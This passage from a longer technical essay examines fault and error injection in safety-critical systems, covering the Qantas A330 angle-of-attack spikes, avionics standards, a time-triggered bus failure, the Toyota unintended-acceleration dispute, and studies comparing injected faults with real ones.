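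In the early 1990s Airbus had used peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations to look for design errors in this system, but none of them found the gap. According to the ATSB, Airbus had not fully considered what frequent spikes might do. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 per hundred million hours. The bureau classed the effect as "hazardous" because a worse outcome was very unlikely. Certification rules allow a hazardous failure about once in ten million hours, so the design met its target even with the flaw. The same rate would have been about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion hours, although a rate based on a single event is very rough.

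#### Attempts to reproduce the spikes

Investigators never found out what made the unit mislabel its data. They considered software bugs, faulty hardware, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval radio station near the flight path, and found each unlikely. FlightGlobal reported that tests partway through the investigation had found no anomaly that could explain the event. There was too little evidence to determine whether a particle strike was the cause. SIDC writes that the bureau considered a strike extremely unlikely, but the final report leaves the question open. Dyer, who advised the investigation, thinks a strike was the likely cause.

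The investigators also tested the equipment with neutrons, mainly at a single energy of 14 million electronvolts. These tests did not reproduce the symptoms either. The Soft Error Experts suggest that a source with a wider range of energies, up to hundreds of millions of electronvolts, might have been better.

A negative result like this proves little, as a rough calculation shows. The investigation estimated from theory that a unit at cruising altitude would have 1.96 upsets per 100,000 hours. Units of this type had run for more than 128 million hours in total, so at that rate they would have had about 2,500 upsets. The spikes are known to have started on only three occasions. If particles caused all three, about one upset in 800 led to the problem, and a tester would need some 2,500 upsets in the beam for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even that many might not be enough with an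 ordinary unit, which might never produce the spikes. Two of the three occasions involved the same unit, and the ATSB thought it likely that only a few units were susceptible.

Airbus fixed the filter without knowing the cause by redesigning the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit could no longer affect it. Northrop Grumman, which made the unit, had a harder job because the unit's built-in tests did not check for this kind of error. The company tried having the unit compare the data and labels it sent with those it should have sent, but the ATSB records that this slowed other tasks that had to run very frequently. Northrop Grumman later changed the self-tests in a different way, so that a unit would be more likely to stop sending data and report a fault.

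Flight 72 is a good argument for injecting errors rather than faults. A tester who fed false angles into the flight-control computers could have found the flaw without any idea of what might cause such angles, but only if she tried the right timing. Single spikes would never have revealed it. If she had sent pairs of spikes, each spike a tenth of a second long, with random gaps of up to ten seconds, only about one pair in a hundred would have had its second spike at the critical moment. If she had read the specification, she could have tried a gap of 1.2 seconds straight away, much as Piper and colleagues chose their lock budgets after reading the operating system's code.

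### What avionics guidance asks for

Today's standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Under this standard, developers should run two kinds of tests based on the software's requirements. Normal-range tests use valid inputs, and functions that depend on time, such as filters, should be run through several cycles. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs and conditions, including invalid values, abnormal start-ups, tasks that exceed their allotted time, and state transitions that the requirements forbid. Developers should also work out how incoming data from other systems could go wrong. False spikes in angle-of-attack data would clearly count, although DO-178C does not specify a test with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

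Fault injection is one way to create these conditions, but DO-178C has no separate objective for it. A developer can often create them all by feeding bad values to the program's inputs. Corrupting a register while the program runs instead imitates a hardware fault, which aircraft makers deal with mainly in the safety assessment of the whole system.

RTCA's DO-254, from 2000, covers electronic hardware. It calls for additional assurance at the two most critical levels and describes several ways to provide it, including architectural redundancy, service experience with the product, formal proof, and analysis of the functions that matter for safety. Fault injection could support that analysis, but it isn't one of the named methods, and an applicant can use others. Neither document has tables like those in ISO 26262, which grade fault injection by name at each level of risk.

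Regulators have also published guidance on radiation. Daniels lists a 2018 EASA certification memorandum, an EASA safety bulletin last revised in 2021 and a 2016 FAA report on protective techniques. EASA's certification memoranda create no legal obligations. Manufacturers can measure how often a chip suffers upsets with beam tests, but they can also rely on existing data for similar chips. DO-248C, RTCA's companion to DO-178C, explains how software can protect against upsets, with suggestions that include error-correcting codes, voting, three copies of critical values, range checks on pointers, and filtering input data. Someone still has to find out whether these protections work, even when they meet their specifications, as the filter on the A330 did.

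Some teams have gone further and irradiated a working flight-control computer. *Closed-Loop Neutron Particle Effects Testing on a Recoverable Flight Control Computer* (Eure, Belcastro and colleagues) describes how engineers from NASA, Honeywell and Old Dominion University connected such a computer to a simulated Boeing 737 and put it in a neutron beam at Los Alamos. The computer sent commands to the simulator and received the simulated aircraft's response, so the team could see whether an upset would have disturbed the flight. The computer had a new architecture for recovering quickly from errors, and *Testing a Flight Control System for Neutron-Induced Disturbances* (Belcastro, Eure and Hess, 2006) reports that it did recover. Such a test measures the effect on the aircraft as well as on the chip, but the team cannot choose which bits the beam flips and so cannot test a particular sequence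 of errors.

### The bus that let one faulty node mislead the others

The many computers in a modern vehicle have to exchange data reliably. In *The Time-Triggered Architecture*, Kopetz and Bauer describe an architecture that connects them through a strict timetable. The computers, called nodes, share a common clock, and each may transmit only in its own time slot. The timetable sets when each message is due, so the other nodes can detect a missing message at once. Honeywell adopted the architecture for aircraft controls, and Audi adopted it for cars. The nodes communicate using a protocol called TTP/C.

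In the original layout, every node was attached to a shared cable, the bus, and kept a list of the nodes it counted as working. If a message arrived late or damaged, the receivers removed its sender from their lists. This works as long as all the healthy nodes agree about which messages were good. The protocol assumed that they would, because any fault would either lie with the sender and look the same to every receiver, or lie with a single receiver.

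#### Signals slightly off specification

A sender can also fail in a way that affects receivers differently. Suppose the specification requires a message to arrive within 10 microseconds of its scheduled time. Engineers give receivers slightly more tolerance than this so that they never reject a valid message, but the exact limit varies between receivers. One might accept messages up to 10.5 microseconds late and another up to 12. If a damaged node sends a message 11 microseconds late, the second receiver accepts it and the first rejects it, although both work as designed. A voltage halfway between a clear 0 and a clear 1 can have the same effect. Engineers call these "slightly off specification" faults.

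Suppose one of seven nodes sends such a message. Four of the healthy nodes accept it and two reject it, so their lists no longer match. In TTP/C, a message's checksum also depends on the sender's list, so a node rejects messages from any node whose list differs from its own. The two that rejected the late message now reject everything from the other four. Each node regularly checks whether it has accepted more messages than it has rejected, and takes itself out of service if it hasn't. The two healthy nodes in the minority therefore take themselves out of service, while the faulty node can stay on the bus.

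The designers had placed a guardian between each node and the bus to keep nodes from transmitting in each other's slots. Such a guardian can silence a node that transmits constantly, but it doesn't help much against a message sent in the right slot but slightly late.

#### The experiments

Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture*, injected faults into a node, either through software or by exposing a chip to heavy ions, and watched how the rest of the system reacted. Engineers usually remove a chip's lid before this kind of test because the ions cannot get through the packaging.

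Errors from the faulty node spread to healthy nodes on the bus. Ademaj and colleagues warn that this may leave the system in an inconsistent state, in which its nodes disagree.

The team then repeated the same experiments with a star layout and observed no spread of errors with either method. In this layout, each node has its own line to a central device, the star coupler, which passes messages on to the other nodes. The coupler also acts as the guardian. It stores the timetable and is physically separate from the nodes, so a fault in a node is unlikely to disable it. It can also clean up a marginal signal or block it. A message 11 microseconds late may still be borderline for the coupler, but the coupler's decision applies to all receivers, so they no longer have to evaluate the original signal separately.

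#### Did injection reveal something the designers had not assumed?

These experiments are perhaps the best evidence that injection can find failures outside the designers' assumptions. The bus protocol assumed that a faulty sender would look the same to every node, and it relied on this to keep the nodes in agreement. Faults in a single node broke that agreement. The heavy-ion results matter most because they show conclusively that radiation can produce the injected errors. But the ions leave more charge in a chip than most particles it meets in use, and the test source delivers far more particles than the chip would normally meet. The experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how often they would occur in an aircraft or a car.

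Injection exposed a kind of failure that was already known. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists had studied "Byzantine faults", in which a node sends conflicting information to different receivers. The designers of the bus knew that their protocol covered only some kinds of fault, which is one reason they had added guardians. But they could not know from theory whether a disturbance inside one real chip would cause trouble in the others.

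Ademaj and colleagues write that the star's couplers guarantee consistency "even in the presence of arbitrary node failures", but no number of injections could show that. Repeating the experiments that had broken the bus is a good way to check that the new layout fixes the known problem, but it gives less evidence about faults that neither method happened to produce. The general guarantee has to come from an argument about how the coupler works, and from evidence that the coupler does not itself fail in some unexpected way. Günther Bauer, one of the team, had also written about the architecture with Hermann Kopetz. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures on the bus, so those results are more convincing, but an independent test of the star would have been stronger evidence.

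### Conventions for tests of aircraft systems

An injection result applies to one combination of hardware and software. Engineers who had tested an ELAC with L103+ could not have relied on the result for L104, even though the circuits were identical. After an update, engineers have to repeat at least the injections that involve the changed parts, even if the update is meant to make the system safer.

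The fault model should include sequences of events as well as single events, and a tester should use what she knows about a safety mechanism to choose the sequences. Any fixed delay or threshold in the design is a natural place to start. She can fix a flaw that wrong data exposes before she identifies a physical cause. To say how urgent the repair is, though, she needs some evidence that such data could occur in service. For the A330, that evidence came from the flight recorder. Failing to reproduce a rare fault in the laboratory is weak evidence against a suspected cause unless she can show that the test would probably have triggered the fault.

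Designers should list the faults they expect the system to tolerate, and testers should then inject faults beyond that list. They should watch the healthy parts as closely as the one they corrupt, because on the TTP/C bus the damage appeared in nodes the testers had not corrupted. After a redesign, the old injections serve as a regression test. New ones, preferably chosen by people who did not work on the fix, better test whether the redesign also handles faults its designers did not have in mind.

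## Toyota's throttle software: what a failure under injection proves

From 2000 to 2010, American drivers filed thousands of complaints about cars that sped up on their own. Toyota recalled millions of cars for floor mats that could trap the accelerator and for pedals that stuck, but many owners blamed the electronics. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA engineers to investigate, and they reported in January 2011. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard Bookout v. Toyota, a lawsuit over a 2007 crash in which Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry ran out of control, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Experts for the plaintiffs had made a Camry run away by deliberately stopping part of its throttle software. They had not shown that the software stopped by itself on the road, and the two sides still disagree about how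 much that matters.

### What NASA induced

In these Camrys, the accelerator pedal controls the engine electronically instead of through a cable. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, and a computer sets how far a motor opens the throttle valve, which lets air into the engine. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) examined whether this system had weaknesses that could cause unintended acceleration, and separately whether those weaknesses could realistically show up in customers' cars.

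The team presumed that a flaw existed and searched for it. They had more than 280,000 lines of source code and six cars bought from owners who had complained. On these cars and on test benches, they simulated broken wires and shorted signals to ground, to the power supply and to each other. They also exposed the cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels, which sometimes stalled the engine but never made a car accelerate.

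Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could imitate a real press of the pedal if each had a resistance in a narrow range and they occurred in the right order. The computer would then open the throttle wide without storing a trouble code, the record it keeps when it detects a fault.

NASA found one such fault in a pedal from a complainant's car. A tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that grows out of tin plating, had connected the two sensor outputs with a resistance of 248 ohms. The team put a 248-ohm short into a 2005 Camry. If the short appeared while the car was moving, the computer detected it and limited the throttle. If it appeared while the car was off, and the driver started the engine with the pedal partly pressed, the computer stored no trouble code. A slow press on the pedal then gave a jumpy response and could open the throttle fully. In every case the throttle closed when the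 driver released the pedal, so the whisker could not cause a runaway without a second fault. If pairs of faults were causing crashes, single faults should have left trouble codes in many other cars, but the warranty records showed no such pattern.

NASA also considered a software malfunction that would open the throttle and that the chip monitoring the main processor would not detect. The team found no path to such a malfunction in the code and concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described. They added that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". They could not observe the inside of the throttle computer during their tests, and they induced most of the faults on its wiring. For corrupted memory, they relied on protections they believed the computer had, including error-correcting memory and spare copies of critical variables.

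### Killing one task in a moving car

Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert, spent about 18 months with Toyota's code and found gaps in those protections. According to his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the main processor ran 24 small programs called tasks. The operating system kept a table in memory of which tasks should run, and a single flipped bit there could stop one of them. The most important task, labeled Task X in the slides, read the pedal and the cruise-control switches and wrote a throttle command into memory. Another task read that command and drove the throttle motor. If Task X stopped, the motor kept following the last command, and the accelerator had no effect.

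Toyota had built four layers of protection:

- **Spare copies.** The software kept second copies of many variables, but not of the operating system's table or the throttle command.
- **Fail-safe modes.** All five ran inside Task X, so they died with it.
- **A watchdog timer.** This resets the processor unless the software keeps checking in. A routine driven by the clock did the checking in, and it carried on when most tasks were dead.
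- **The monitor chip.** It compared its own reading of the brake switch with the main processor's. After Task X died the main processor's reading was frozen, so the next press or release of the brake caused a mismatch, and the monitor cut the throttle.

Testers then killed tasks artificially in real cars, with Toyota's help, according to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015). In one run, they killed Task X with the cruise control set to 68 mph, and the car accelerated to more than 90 mph. No fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. In another run, they killed the task at about 45 mph while the driver had a foot lightly on the brake. The accelerator stopped working, and no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds. The monitor cut the throttle only after the driver took the foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

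Barr also listed what happened when each of the 24 tasks died alone, drawing on vehicle tests and the source code:

| Response to the dead task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| None, in at least one vehicle test | 15 |
| Throttle cut or engine stall, but only after the driver moved a pedal | 4 |
| Engine stall | 4 |
| Reset by the watchdog | 1 |

Barr said that hardware faults and software bugs could corrupt the task table. He said that the main processor's memory had no error correction, although NASA had been told it did. Another risk was the stack, a 4,096-byte area for temporary data that sat next to the operating system's own data. An overflow there could overwrite the task table. Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41% of the stack. Barr calculated 94%, which leaves about 250 bytes, not counting functions that call themselves and can use an unpredictable amount.

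### Why the plaintiffs called this a defect

Barr's criticism of the design does not depend on anyone having seen Task X stop running on the road. Bits flip and complicated programs contain bugs, so a system that can kill people has to stay safe when one value is corrupted. Toyota's engineers presumably expected memory errors too, since they kept spare copies of many variables. Yet they kept no copy of the throttle command, even though the motor task cannot distinguish a corrupted command from one caused by a driver pressing the pedal.

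The fact that nobody saw the failure in testing also proves little. NASA estimated that there was about one complaint of unintended acceleration per 1.4 billion miles across all makes. Toyota reported 35 million miles of system-level testing between 2005 and 2010. If every complaint were genuine and Toyota's cars were typical, that much driving would produce an average of 0.025 events, or about a one-in-forty chance of seeing one. A driver who restarted the car after a task death would also find the engine working normally.

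As a fix, Barr proposed that the monitor chip reset the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. By his account, the chip had enough spare memory and processing time to do this, and the change would have added nothing to the cost of each car. Toyota had little need to know how often the failure happened before making such a cheap fix.

### Why NHTSA thought it explained no accident

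In 2015, NHTSA turned down a request to investigate low-speed surges in the Toyota Corolla. Those cars had a throttle computer from another supplier, with different software, but the agency still assessed Barr's theory. It objected that he had not identified the defect that killed Task X or the driving conditions that triggered it, and that nobody had reproduced the failure in real driving. Barr had called the number of possible tests effectively infinite, since 24 tasks can die in more than 16 million combinations. In NHTSA's view, this made the theory impossible to evaluate scientifically.

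The failure to reproduce it is weak evidence, as the 0.025 figure above shows. NHTSA had a better argument against the theory, based on the injection results. When Task X was killed on purpose, pressing or releasing the accelerator changed nothing, the car suddenly lost power when the driver braked, and the monitor's brake check produced fault codes. If tasks were dying on the road, some owners should have reported these symptoms. The agency searched complaints and warranty data for Toyotas with this type of throttle and found no sign of them. Most people who complained of sudden acceleration described a surge from low speed as they pressed the brake, but a throttle that freezes while the engine is idling stays at idle and would not cause that surge.

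NHTSA also had a rival explanation that it knew to be common, which was that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. In 17 Corolla crashes with usable data recorders, 15 drivers said the car had accelerated after they braked. The recorders showed no braking in 12 of the 17 crashes, and no braking until the moment of impact in 4 others. North Carolina police reports from 2004 to 2008 included 2,411 crashes in which drivers admitted to hitting the wrong pedal, from which NHTSA estimated more than 16,000 such crashes a year nationwide.

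This evidence fits parking-lot crashes much better than Bookout's. She was coming off an interstate, and the recorder in a 2005 Camry stores nothing from before a crash. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*, a commentary critical of Toyota, she pulled the parking brake and left skid marks of 100 and 50 feet. The marks are good evidence that she was trying to stop, though they can't show which pedal she was pressing. Barr also relied on testimony that she was braking and on another expert's view that the car would have stopped sooner with the throttle closed. He admitted that he "cannot identify with 100% certainty the specific software defects", but thought an undetected death of Task X more likely than not.

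His account has a gap. If Task X had died while Bookout was on the accelerator, her first press of the brake should have cut the power. So either the monitor's check failed, or the task died when she was already braking. In the second case, the throttle would normally have been nearly closed unless she was pressing both pedals, so something else would have had to open it. Barr answered that one corruption can both kill the task and change the throttle command. NHTSA replied that no test had shown this, and that there was no evidence of the brake check failing in the injection tests. In a parallel federal case over another Camry, Barr had submitted a report in August 2013 on a separate bug that could open the throttle to 84 degrees even from a standstill. In its order in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), the US District Court for the Central District of California excluded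 that report because it came months late, and did not rule on whether the bug was real.

The vehicle tests are therefore convincing evidence that the driver loses control of the throttle when one task dies, but much weaker evidence about what happened to Bookout, because that depends on steps that nobody induced.

### What the jury decided

On 24 October 2013 the jury found that electronic defects had caused the crash and awarded $3 million in compensation (Los Angeles Times, *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case*, 2013). It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for others, which allowed it to consider punitive damages. The two sides settled confidentially the next day, before the jury could set the amount of those damages (Claims Journal, *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict*, 2013). The verdict was the first against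 Toyota among hundreds of lawsuits by people who said their cars had accelerated without warning (Insurance Journal, 2013).

A civil jury decides what probably happened in one crash. It does not have to work out how often Task X dies, or even which defect was responsible. In the St. John case, the judge acknowledged that no single expert had traced the collision to an identified defect, and held that the law did not require one to (Selna, 2013, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*). He let the design-defect claim go to trial and dismissed the manufacturing-defect and negligence claims.

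NHTSA's refusal doesn't show that the software was safe either, because the agency stated that it was not ruling out a safety defect.

### How engineers deal with a failure seen only under injection

Engineers judge the design and the accident separately, and ask for different evidence in each case. They can find the design defective if a credible fault can produce the bad state and nothing contains the consequences. A flipped bit in unprotected memory is a credible fault. Under ISO 26262, a fault that killed Task X would be classed as a single-point or residual fault, and the developer would have to protect against it or justify not doing so, even if no crash had occurred. (The standard was first published in 2011, so it did not apply to the 2005 Camry.) The developer would not have to protect against a state that only the tester's tools could create.

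Engineers need evidence from the field to say that the failure caused an accident. NASA's work on the tin whisker is a good model. The team found a physical cause in a used part, measured it, reproduced its effect in a car, worked out what traces it should leave in other cars and then looked for them. In its report, NASA used the word "findings" only for conclusions that both vehicle tests and field evidence supported. It put the possibility that a second pedal fault might cause unintended acceleration in a separate list of "observations", where it still served as a warning to designers.

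As with the A330's filter, engineers can often fix a problem before they know its cause. NASA pointed out that closing the throttle when the driver brakes guards against electronic, software and mechanical failures.

If a failure leaves no trace, engineers may never get evidence of it from the field. NASA noted that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could capture the state of the software before an incident, and Barr complained that Toyota should have logged its errors. When injection exposes a failure whose evidence a restart would erase, engineers should add logging for it as well as repair it, so that they can find out whether it ever happens in cars on the road.

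## Experiments comparing injected faults with real ones

A tester who flips a bit or plants a bug hopes the system will react as it would to a particle strike or a programmer's mistake. Researchers can check this by running the same program with the convenient faults and with faults they trust more, then comparing how often and how it fails. Evaluators of language models do something similar when they check whether a model's response to attacks on its activations predicts its response to attacks through prompts. In the experiments below, the mismatch ranges from almost nothing to a factor of more than 200.

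### Errors in flip-flops and errors in registers

Testers often inject hardware errors into registers or program variables, because software can reach them and simulations at that level run fast. Registers are made of one-bit stores called flip-flops, but a processor also contains many flip-flops that no program can read or write, such as those that hold control signals or half-finished results. A particle can hit any flip-flop, so injecting only into registers misses some of the targets.

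Cho, Mirkhani and colleagues (2013), in *Quantitative evaluation of soft error injection techniques for robust system design*, measured how much results depend on where errors are injected. They used two processor designs: LEON, which carries out instructions in order, and IVM, a more complex design that reorders them. They injected errors into flip-flops as a baseline, then into registers and program variables, and compared how often each technique led to outcomes such as a silently wrong result. Schirmeier and Breddemann (2019), in *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison*, report that the register and variable rates in that study differed from the baseline by up to a factor of 45. Some were too high and others too low, so a tester can't correct them by multiplying by a constant.

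Some of the same researchers looked for the cause in *Rethinking Error Injection for Effective Resilience* (Mirkhani, Cho and colleagues, 2014). They made 480,000 injections into the two designs and examined the errors that reached the registers. In IVM, only 15% of these errors arrived as a single flipped bit, and more than 60% as two to ten flipped bits. In LEON, about 45% arrived as a single flipped bit. About a third of the errors in IVM also arrived over several clock cycles instead of all at once.

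The cruise-control register from the first section shows how one flip can become several. If a particle hits the register, it changes one bit of the correct value, 01100100. But if the particle hits a control signal, the processor may save a wrong result in the register, such as 55 (00110111), which differs from the correct value in four bits. A tester who flips one register bit at a time would never produce this error.

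The flip-flop baseline is itself a model of the effects of particle strikes. Mirkhani and colleagues treat it as the gold standard because engineers at IBM had compared flip-flop injection with irradiation of a real processor and found that the results matched closely.

Schirmeier and Breddemann injected faults one level lower, in gates, the small circuits that combine individual bits. They studied the Arm Cortex-M0, a simple processor with 20,956 gates, 840 flip-flops and 508 register bits. They ran 18 programs under five injection techniques, with 20,000 injections for each combination, or 1.8 million in all. The other techniques produced between about half and 13.7 times the share of silently wrong results that gate-level injection did. For one program, the share of runs in which the processor locked up was 19 times as high as with gate-level injection.

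They argue that much of this gap comes from comparing percentages rather than counts. Most gates have no influence on the program at a given moment, while a register often holds a value that the program is about to use. Suppose 1% of gate flips and 20% of register flips spoil the result. That is about 210 of 20,956 gates and 102 of 508 register bits, so the percentages differ by a factor of 20 but the counts differ only by a factor of about two.

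Percentages also don't account for how long a program runs. One test program, a version of bubble sort with extra code to detect errors, took 24.6 million clock cycles, compared with 0.58 million for the plain version. If the extra code cut the share of harmful flips by a factor of ten, the protected program would still produce about four times as many wrong results despite its better percentage, because it would face 42 times as many flips per run.

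Schirmeier and Breddemann therefore estimated the total number of failures by scaling up the share of failing injections to all the places and times a fault could occur. When they ranked the programs by this number, register injection led to the same choice as gate-level injection in almost every case. They limit this conclusion to low-end processors. IVM would be a harder test because most errors there reach the registers as several flipped bits.

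Cho and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility, writing that "accuracy is not necessarily a requirement" if an injection technique leads designers to the right decisions.

### Simulated bit flips and a neutron beam

*Demystifying Soft Error Assessment Strategies on ARM CPUs* (Chatzidimitriou, Bodmann and colleagues, 2019) compared fault injection in a simulated processor with tests of a real chip in a neutron beam. It covered only one processor, an Arm Cortex-A9 running Linux. The simulation came very close to the beam on silently wrong results but differed significantly on crashes, according to *Soft Error Effects on Arm Microprocessors* (Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by an overlapping team.

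For the follow-up, the team added a second processor, the simpler Cortex-A5, and ran four programs on each chip, both with Linux and without an operating system. Each of the 16 combinations spent at least 100 hours in the beam. The team calculated that this equals more than 18 million years of natural exposure. They also simulated the two processors and injected 176,000 single bit flips into the simulated caches, registers and tables that translate memory addresses.

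A beam gives a failure rate directly. To get one from the simulation, the team calculated

predicted rate = r × (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …)

where r is the rate at which a single bit flips, s₁ is the number of bits in the first part of the processor and a₁ is the share of flips there that cause a failure. The A5's data cache, for example, has 262,144 bits, each of which flips at a rate of 0.000237 FIT, so the whole cache suffers about 62 FIT of flips. If a fifth of them changed the program's output, the cache would contribute about 12 FIT of wrong results.

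The team also measured the flip rate, r, in the beam by filling a cache with a known pattern and counting the bits that changed. The comparison therefore tests the simulated failure shares and the list of parts, but not whether engineers could have predicted r without a beam.

| Chip and type of failure | Failure rate in the beam, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| A5, silently wrong result | From 3.7 times lower to 4.3 times higher |
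| A5, program crash | 1.1 to 6.6 times lower |
| A9, silently wrong result | From 39 times lower to 9.5 times higher |
| A9, program crash | 12 to 244 times higher |

Ten of the 14 predictions for silently wrong results were within a factor of five of the rates measured under the beam. The least accurate prediction was for matrix multiplication on the A9, where the beam caused so few wrong results that the measured rate is itself uncertain.

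For crashes on the A9, however, every prediction was far too low. Bodmann and colleagues attribute this to parts of the chip that the simulation leaves out. The A5 was a stand-alone processor, but the A9 shared its chip with a second core and a block of programmable logic, and needed extra circuits to connect them. Neutrons hit those circuits too, and errors there tend to hang the processor without changing a result. An engineer relying only on the simulation would have estimated wrong results fairly well but greatly underestimated crashes. More injections would not have helped, since none could reach circuits missing from the model.

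Beam measurements also have errors. The beam can hit parts of the test board outside the processor, which makes the failure rate look too high, and nobody knows exactly how many neutrons arrive. These errors are unlikely to explain a factor of 244, though, especially as the same method gave no such gap on the A5.

Wei and colleagues found a similar split when they compared injecting errors into a compiler's intermediate code with injecting them into the machine code. Schirmeier and Breddemann report that the rates of silently wrong results agreed well but the crash rates did not. Good agreement on one type of failure is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021), in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, warn of "severe pitfalls" in a related shortcut, measuring hardware and software vulnerability separately.

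### Planted bugs that ordinary tests would catch

For software, the best substitute for a neutron beam is a record of bugs that programmers really made. Henrique Madeira of the University of Coimbra and his colleagues examined hundreds of bug fixes in open-source programs and identified the most common kinds of mistake, such as a missing function call or a missing "if" condition. Their technique, G-SWFIT, inserts these mistakes into other programs.

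A planted bug can be of a realistic kind but in an unrealistic place. Natella, Cotroneo, Madeira and colleagues tested this with more than 3.8 million experiments in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013). They reasoned that a tester should imitate the bugs that remain in a finished product. A planted bug that makes many of the developers' own tests fail is a poor imitation, because the developers would have found and fixed it before release.

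Natella's doctoral thesis, *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection* (2011), describes the experiments in detail. The team tested two widely used databases, MySQL and PostgreSQL, and RTEMS, a small operating system for embedded computers, including safety-critical ones. The team planted one bug at a time and ran 50 of the developers' tests on each faulty version. They called a bug unrepresentative if more than half of those tests caught it.

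| | MySQL | PostgreSQL | RTEMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 231,851 | 366,844 | 5,863 |
| Code that the full test suite runs | 76% | 66% | 96% |
| Bugs planted | 39,539 | 32,915 | 3,962 |
| Unrepresentative bugs | 15% | 23% | 72% |

The 72% comes from RTEMS, the smallest and most thoroughly tested of the three systems. Thorough testing leaves few bugs undetected, so the developers would have caught most of the bugs that a tool plants in RTEMS. This is awkward for safety engineers, because the programs they care about most are usually the best tested.

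The threshold of half the tests is arbitrary, but moving it makes little difference, because most of the bugs broke either fewer than 20% or more than 90% of the tests. If anything, the threshold is lenient, since a developer would investigate a bug that broke even one test.

The team also checked whether the bugs that escaped the tests were hard to find. They took more than 9,000 planted bugs in MySQL that at most three of the 50 tests had caught, and ran each faulty version for half an hour under a workload that imitates a busy order-processing system. Only 2.4% of the bugs caused a failure, which is good evidence that they are well hidden, as real leftover bugs are. It doesn't show that they resemble real bugs in other ways, such as the damage they do once triggered.

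The location of a planted bug influenced whether it was representative, but the kind of mistake had no significant effect. Natella used simple measures of the code, such as function length, to predict where bugs would escape testing, and could leave out up to 69% of the planted bugs this way.

Unrepresentative bugs can badly distort an estimate of how well a safety mechanism works. Suppose a mechanism contains the effects of 95% of the crude bugs that tests would catch but only 50% of the subtle ones. With the mix that the team found in RTEMS, 72% crude and 28% subtle, the measured containment rate would be 0.72 × 95% + 0.28 × 50%, or about 82%. In the finished product, where the crude bugs are gone, the rate would be 50%.

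### Corrupting the interface instead of planting a bug

Many companies build their products around components from other suppliers and don't have the source code, which makes it hard to plant bugs accurately. Many planted bugs also never have any effect, so the tests that use them are wasted. Testers therefore often leave the component alone and corrupt the data that passes between it and the rest of the program. This method, called error injection at the component's interface, works only if the corrupted data resemble what a buggy component would produce.

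In 2006, Moraes and colleagues asked whether corrupting a component's interface is equivalent to planting bugs inside the component. They tried both methods on the same systems, corrupting the interface by flipping bits, substituting extreme values such as the most negative integer, or passing invalid pointers. Jarboui and colleagues had already made a similar comparison on Linux, using known bugs instead of planted ones. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (Natella, Winter and colleagues, 2018) reviews both studies and reports that the two methods led to different proportions of crashes and wrong results. On Linux, for instance, corrupting the requests that programs send to the operating system did not reproduce the effects of bugs in device drivers, which sit several layers further down.

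These studies compared the failures at the end of the chain. In *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) examined the interface between a program and a library, a collection of ready-made functions that programs can use. They tested three libraries: SQLite, a database; Libxml2, which reads and writes XML documents; and Libbzip2, which compresses files. They ran a program with the intact library and recorded every value the library wrote to memory the program could reach. Then they planted a bug in the library, ran the program again and compared the two records, repeating this for 2,957 bugs.

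Existing injection tools typically corrupt a single bit or byte, or return a false error code. Lanzaro and colleagues found that real damage at the interface is usually much larger. Of the bugs that corrupted interface data, 50% to 60% affected more than eight bytes, the most the processor handles in one operation. The median amount of corrupted data was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library.

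The return value, which a function hands back to report a result or an error, was a poor indicator of the damage. When it was wrong, other data were also corrupted in 75% of cases, so a tool that changes only the return value imitates only the other 25%. Many failures also happened when the return value was right. In SQLite, it was wrong in only 22.5% of failures, so a program that checks only return values would miss most of them.

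The "actual" errors in the title come from planted bugs, because a mature library such as SQLite has too few known bugs for a study of this size. Lanzaro and colleagues rely on earlier work to argue that planted bugs are close enough to real ones. In one such study, Daran and Thévenod-Fosse traced the errors from 12 real bugs and 24 planted ones through a small safety-critical program and found that the two sets of errors overlapped. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it covers only 12 real bugs in one small program.

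Natella, Winter and colleagues repeated the study with 10,287 planted bugs in ten programs, including a video encoder and a route planner. They again found that bugs often corrupt large amounts of data. They also looked at three ways in which a bug can show itself at the interface:

| What the rest of the program received | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Corrupted data with no warning | 45.8% |
| An error signal, with no corrupted data | 38.2% |
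| Both | 16.0% |

A tester who only forces error codes thus imitates the middle row and misses the other two.

Corrupted integers often became 0 or 1, or were off by a small amount, and single flipped bits were uncommon. This matters for safety mechanisms such as the range checks in the engine controller from the first section. A speed of 97 in place of 100 passes any sensible range check, whereas a flipped bit will often produce an implausible value that the check would catch.

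### Does an injected fault have to be realistic?

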